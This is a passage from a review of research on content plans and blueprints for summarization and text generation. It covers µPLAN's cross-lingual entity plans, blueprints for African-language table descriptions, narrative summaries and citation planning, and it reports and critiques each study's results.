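µPLAN also tests the trained models on CrossSum, a set of news articles with short summaries in many languages. For French, entailment rose from 33.39 without a plan to 47.63 with one, and ROUGE rose by about a point. Averaged over all languages, entailment rose by a similar amount, but ROUGE was only about 9 for both models because training on four languages had made them forget many of the others.

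The authors briefly tried PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model with 340 billion parameters, by showing it one example of the task and no plan. It averaged 34.44 on ROUGE and 33.71 on entailment for English articles, below the much smaller trained models, and it often wrote in English when asked for Czech. This test does not show how well a large model would do with a plan.

### Changing what is in the plan

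Several variants tested which features of the plan matter. The scores below are averages for English articles:

| Plan | ROUGE | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Names in both languages (standard µPLAN) | 38.30 | 47.39 |
| Names in the source language only | 38.14 | 47.72 |
| Names in the summary's language only | 37.97 | 47.37 |
| Names in shuffled order | 38.01 | 46.25 |
| 20% of names missing during training | 38.34 | 47.46 |
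| 30% of names missing during training | 38.17 | 46.55 |
| Oracle plan, names in both languages | 48.28 | 40.83 |

Huot and colleagues conclude that plans in both languages work best. But the differences are tiny, and plans in the source language alone had a slightly higher entailment score. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from listing entities at all, rather than from pairing their names across languages. Shuffling the names also made little difference, so they concluded that the order matters little.

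Leaving a fifth of the names out of the training plans did not lower the scores. The µPLAN paper takes this as a sign that the method tolerates imperfect annotation. The omissions might still matter to someone editing a plan, because a model trained on incomplete plans learns that summaries can include names missing from the plan.

For the oracle plans, the researchers gave the model the entities from the reference summary and had it continue from there. ROUGE rose by ten points, partly because the plan supplied names that the reference contains. Entailment fell by more than six points, to slightly below the no-plan baseline. The researchers attribute this drop to the references, whose openings often mention things that the body of the article does not. When a plan contains an unsupported name, the model tends to write about it.

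### The claim that plans are easy to edit

The paper concludes that µPLAN's plans "can be easily edited", either by a program that filters the entities or by a person. The main support for this is the oracle experiment, in which software replaced the model's plan with another one and the summary changed a great deal as a result. The replacement worked about as well when the names were in only one language, so in principle a user could write the plan in whichever of the two languages they know.

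However, the experiment replaced whole plans with ones taken from the references. The authors did not test whether deleting or adding single names changed the summary accordingly, and no users took part. They cite their earlier work on English, including Text-Blueprint, which had no user study either.

Editing a plan is also harder across languages than in an English demonstration, because a German reader who needs a summary of an English article may be unable to read the article and check which names in the plan it supports. A program could search the article for the English name in each pair, but the standard name often differs from the article's wording, as "German Empire" does from "German". Huot and colleagues did not test such a filter.

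## Later tests: African languages, long narratives and newer models

µPLAN could look up its entity names in Wikidata. No database lists whole questions in several languages, so a question-and-answer blueprint for a text in another language must either stay in English or go through translation. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, tried both. The paper condenses an Edinburgh undergraduate dissertation that Lapata supervised but did not co-author.

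### Describing tables in eight languages

TaTA (Table-to-Text in African languages) is a dataset for the task of writing a sentence that describes a table of data. One table gives the share of women in Kenya who received antenatal care from a skilled provider, which was 88% in 2003 and 92% in 2008–09. The dataset covers Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá, along with Arabic, English, French and Portuguese. Human translators produced the sentences, so each example exists in every language.

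Haussmann built the blueprints much as Narayan, Maynez and colleagues had in 2022, but dropped any pair with a number that was not in the table. A typical blueprint had two or three pairs. In one multilingual set-up, the model wrote the blueprint in English and then the sentence in the target language. In the other, Haussmann translated the training blueprints with Google Translate, so the model learned to write both the blueprint and the sentence in the target language.

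Measures of word overlap are nearly useless here, because a large table supports a huge number of correct sentences. TaTA therefore introduced STATA, a metric trained on human judgements of whether a sentence was understandable and agreed with its table. STATA scores a sentence between 0 and 1 using the table but no reference text. Haussmann retrained it on a smaller model, and this version's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.59, against 0.66 for the original. Haussmann's study had no human evaluation of its own, so its conclusions rest mainly on this metric.

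The models were two versions of mT5, the larger with 1.2 billion parameters:

| Training and test languages | Blueprint | STATA, small model | STATA, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | None | 0.513 | not reported |
| English only | English | 0.523 | not reported |
| All eight | None | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| All eight | English | 0.525 | 0.519 |
| All eight | Translated | 0.542 | 0.544 |

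Haussmann concludes that blueprints make the English sentences more faithful, but the gain is only 0.01. He argues that the gain matters because STATA's scores fall in a narrow range, where "an increase of 0.1 is quite large", but 0.1 is ten times the actual gain. The paper gives the range as 4.9 to 7.2, presumably meaning 0.49 to 0.72. Adding other languages to the training data helped more than blueprints did. The small model trained on all eight languages, with no blueprint, scored 0.551 on English tables.

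In the multilingual tests, both kinds of blueprint lowered the score. English blueprints lowered it more, and models trained on them sometimes mixed languages. One English sentence about Tanzanian women switched to Swahili for "29 percent of women" and wrongly placed the women in the United States.

### Translation errors and ignored blueprints

Haussmann blames the multilingual results on poor translations and on sentences that stray from their blueprints. One English blueprint includes a question about the share of young women in Mali who are in the highest "tercile", or third, for empowerment. The Swahili translation replaced "tercile" with a word for an area or zone, so the question seems to be about a place.

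To see how common such problems were, Haussmann translated TaTA's English sentences automatically and compared the results with the human versions using chrF, which measures overlap in character sequences. On a scale from 0 to 1, French scored 0.80 and Swahili 0.68, but Yorùbá only 0.19.

Translation errors cannot fully explain why blueprints lowered STATA scores. If they were the main problem, blueprints should do the most harm in the languages with the worst translations. The scores for individual languages, which Haussmann calls noisy, fit this pattern only for the larger model. Its blueprints raised STATA in English and in the three languages with the best translations (French, Swahili and Portuguese), and lowered it in the other four. The small model's blueprints lowered STATA in all eight languages. The biggest drop was in English, from 0.551 to 0.529, where the blueprints needed no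 translation. In Yorùbá, the score fell only from 0.567 to 0.563.

The other problem is that the model does not always follow its plan. For the Kenyan table, it planned a correct question and answer, giving 88% as the rate of skilled antenatal care in 2003. It then wrote "The proportion of women with antenatal care from a skilled provider in 2003", which has neither the figure nor a verb. The chrF overlap between blueprints and sentences was 0.61 in the English training data but only 0.39 in the English model's output.

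Haussmann's penalty for repetition may have made this worse. The models sometimes repeated themselves so much that they never moved on from the blueprint to the sentence, so Haussmann penalized them for reusing words they had already generated. But the blueprint and the sentence are generated as one continuous output, so the penalty also discourages the model from using the blueprint's words in the sentence. Haussmann does not discuss this side effect, but suggests that future systems could push the model to use those words.

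Wikidata could solve only part of the translation problem, since it might supply the Yorùbá name for Mali but not a translation of a question about terciles. µPLAN's better results do not show that entity plans transfer between languages better than blueprints do. Huot and colleagues worked only with European languages and had a larger model and far more training data than Haussmann, who had about 7,000 examples, 902 of them in English. The tasks and metrics also differed, and neither study tested the other's kind of plan.

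### Long stories and television episodes

In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) tested blueprints on long English narratives. They used the television transcripts of SummScreen and the short stories of SQuALITY, which has only 50 stories for training. Their model, Phi-3.5-mini, was newer than the 2022 blueprint models but, at 3.8 billion parameters, not much larger.

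A story summary needs more than correct names. One of the researchers' summaries treated the leader of an alien people and a man in a red sash as two characters, when they are the same person. The researchers therefore compared their own version of blueprints with event lists, which set out the main events of a story in order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, used the reference summaries to write the event lists for training.

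They trained the model on each kind of plan in two ways. In the first, the model wrote the plan and then the summary, like the 2022 global blueprint model. In the second, it learned planning and summarizing as separate tasks, and wrote the summary without a plan at test time.

Two of the authors then read five SQuALITY stories, split each summary into single claims and checked them against the story. The table gives percentages:

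| System | Claims the story supports | Main events covered | Plan points found in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 75.33 | 46.82 | – |
| Blueprint, then summary | 67.99 | 36.82 | 70.00 |
| Blueprint as a separate task | 78.41 | 56.36 | 14.00 |
| Event list, then summary | 74.09 | 43.15 | 91.68 |
| Event list as a separate task | 74.15 | 57.01 | 71.92 |
| Claude's event list, then summary | 84.57 | 74.19 | 87.77 |

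Grenander and colleagues conclude that planning did not make the summaries more faithful. Five stories are too few to rank systems this close, but the blueprint model that scored above the baseline wrote no plan at test time. When the model did plan, its plans contained invented details about as often as its summaries did, so summaries that followed a plan closely repeated its errors. Some plans were also so long that they left little room for the summary, and some summaries nearly copied the question-and-answer pairs.

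The automatic entailment score AlignScore gives a more favourable picture. For the model that wrote a blueprint before its summary, it rose from 53.22 to 57.30 on the stories, where the human check found fewer supported claims, and from 45.27 to 49.15 on SummScreen. The 2022 case for blueprints relies heavily on a similar score, although it used a different classifier and a larger human check.

A good plan can help considerably. When the researchers replaced the model's own event lists with Claude's, the summaries covered far more of the main events and a larger share of their claims had support. About 15% of the claims still had no support, because the model tended to follow the plan for a while and then add invented material. AlignScore fell slightly, again contrary to the human readers' judgments.

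The study leaves out the iterative blueprint model, which had the best entailment scores in 2022. The researchers tried an iterative version with event lists, but dropped it because it scored poorly.

### Plans for citations and explanations

Lapata and her co-authors have since used plans made of questions alone. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained LongT5 to plan a list of questions and then write an answer that cites the retrieved web passages. One version wrote its own questions, and the other copied them from questions that software had generated from the passages. Both raised the entailment score only slightly, from 86.73 to about 88. People also checked the citations in 50 answers and found full support for 46.91% of sentences without a plan, 49.41% with the model's own questions and 58.28% with copied ones. Copying ties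 the plan to the source, which the 2022 method did not do. On other datasets, the version that wrote its own questions cited more accurately than ChatGPT (88.11% of sentences against 76.51%), but its answers were less often correct. That comparison included no LongT5 model without a plan, so the advantage may come from training on citations. The study did not test whether users could control the answer by editing the questions.

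Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made control a main aim of *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*. They trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to summarize scientific papers for lay readers, with a plan of questions that call for explanations. In one example, a summary explains the cerebellum by comparing it to a coach. To test control, they deleted all the questions for one type of explanation and measured how much of that type remained in the summaries. On the SciNews dataset, comparisons fell from 2.60% of the text's units to 0.33%, and passages labelled "explanation" fell from 7.88% to 2.11%. This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that deleting part of a plan removes most of the matching content. However, software made the deletions, and the test concerned types of explanation rather than particular facts.

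The same study's faithfulness results favour planning more than Grenander and colleagues' results do. On SciNews, an entailment score rose from 64.10 without a plan to 72.35 with a reimplemented blueprint and 72.40 with the new plans. The new plans had a clearer advantage on VeriScore, which checks claims against outside sources and so measures truth rather than faithfulness. Scores were 0.56 without a plan, 0.62 with blueprints and 0.71 with the new plans. Human raters, who read summaries of 15 papers, put the new plans ahead of blueprints and both ahead of no plan. They judged the human-written summaries the most faithful, although these had an entailment score of only 45.08.

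### Current models across languages

Newer models can summarize a document in another language on request, without special training. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, tested 18 models in six languages and had people check 100 summaries from some of them. In 8% of its summaries, GPT-4, now an old model, stated events that the document did not support. Training on human-written summaries raised this rate for both open models they checked, from 17% to 23% for LLaMa-2-13B and from 12% to 17% for a version of Vicuna-13B. The researchers suspect that the models learned to add background facts, as people do.

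The gap between languages remains wide in more recent models. Ryu and colleagues automatically scored each summary's consistency with the English article from 1 to 5. Direct summaries by the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 4.57 in languages with plentiful training data and 4.08 in those with little. Those by the two-billion-parameter version averaged 3.65 and 1.26. The largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

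Ryu and colleagues also examined the models' internal layers, the successive steps of computation behind each word. They found that summarizing and translating appeared together in the later layers, with no sign that the models first compose a summary and then translate it. Invented details such as numbers and dates became likely at about the same point. A written plan would separate the choice of content from the wording in the other language.

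*DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, tests a related way to split the task, in which models write a summary in English and then translate it. For SEA-LION-v4-27B, this raised chrF (here on a scale of 100) by 4.4 points in languages with little training data and by 1.0 in those with plenty. The paper argues that the extra step reduces omissions and hallucinations, but chrF measures overlap with a reference, not faithfulness. A user could check or edit the English text before translation, though it is a complete summary rather than a plan.

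A shared plan might also keep summaries in different languages consistent with one another. Pernes, Correia and Mendes (2024), in *Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, give the example of an article reporting that Bitcoin uses more electricity than Argentina. A model's French summary mentioned the electricity, while its Spanish one called Bitcoin the most consumed currency in the world. They point out that µPLAN neither enforces nor measures consistency between languages. They instead generated several summaries in each language and chose the most consistent set.

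No published study appears to have tested explicit content plans on current models for cross-lingual summarization. Ryu and colleagues cite µPLAN but did not test plans. The nearest result for a large model is in English. Grenander and colleagues also tried asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to plan before summarizing, and they report, without giving scores, that those prompts worked worse than asking for the summary alone.
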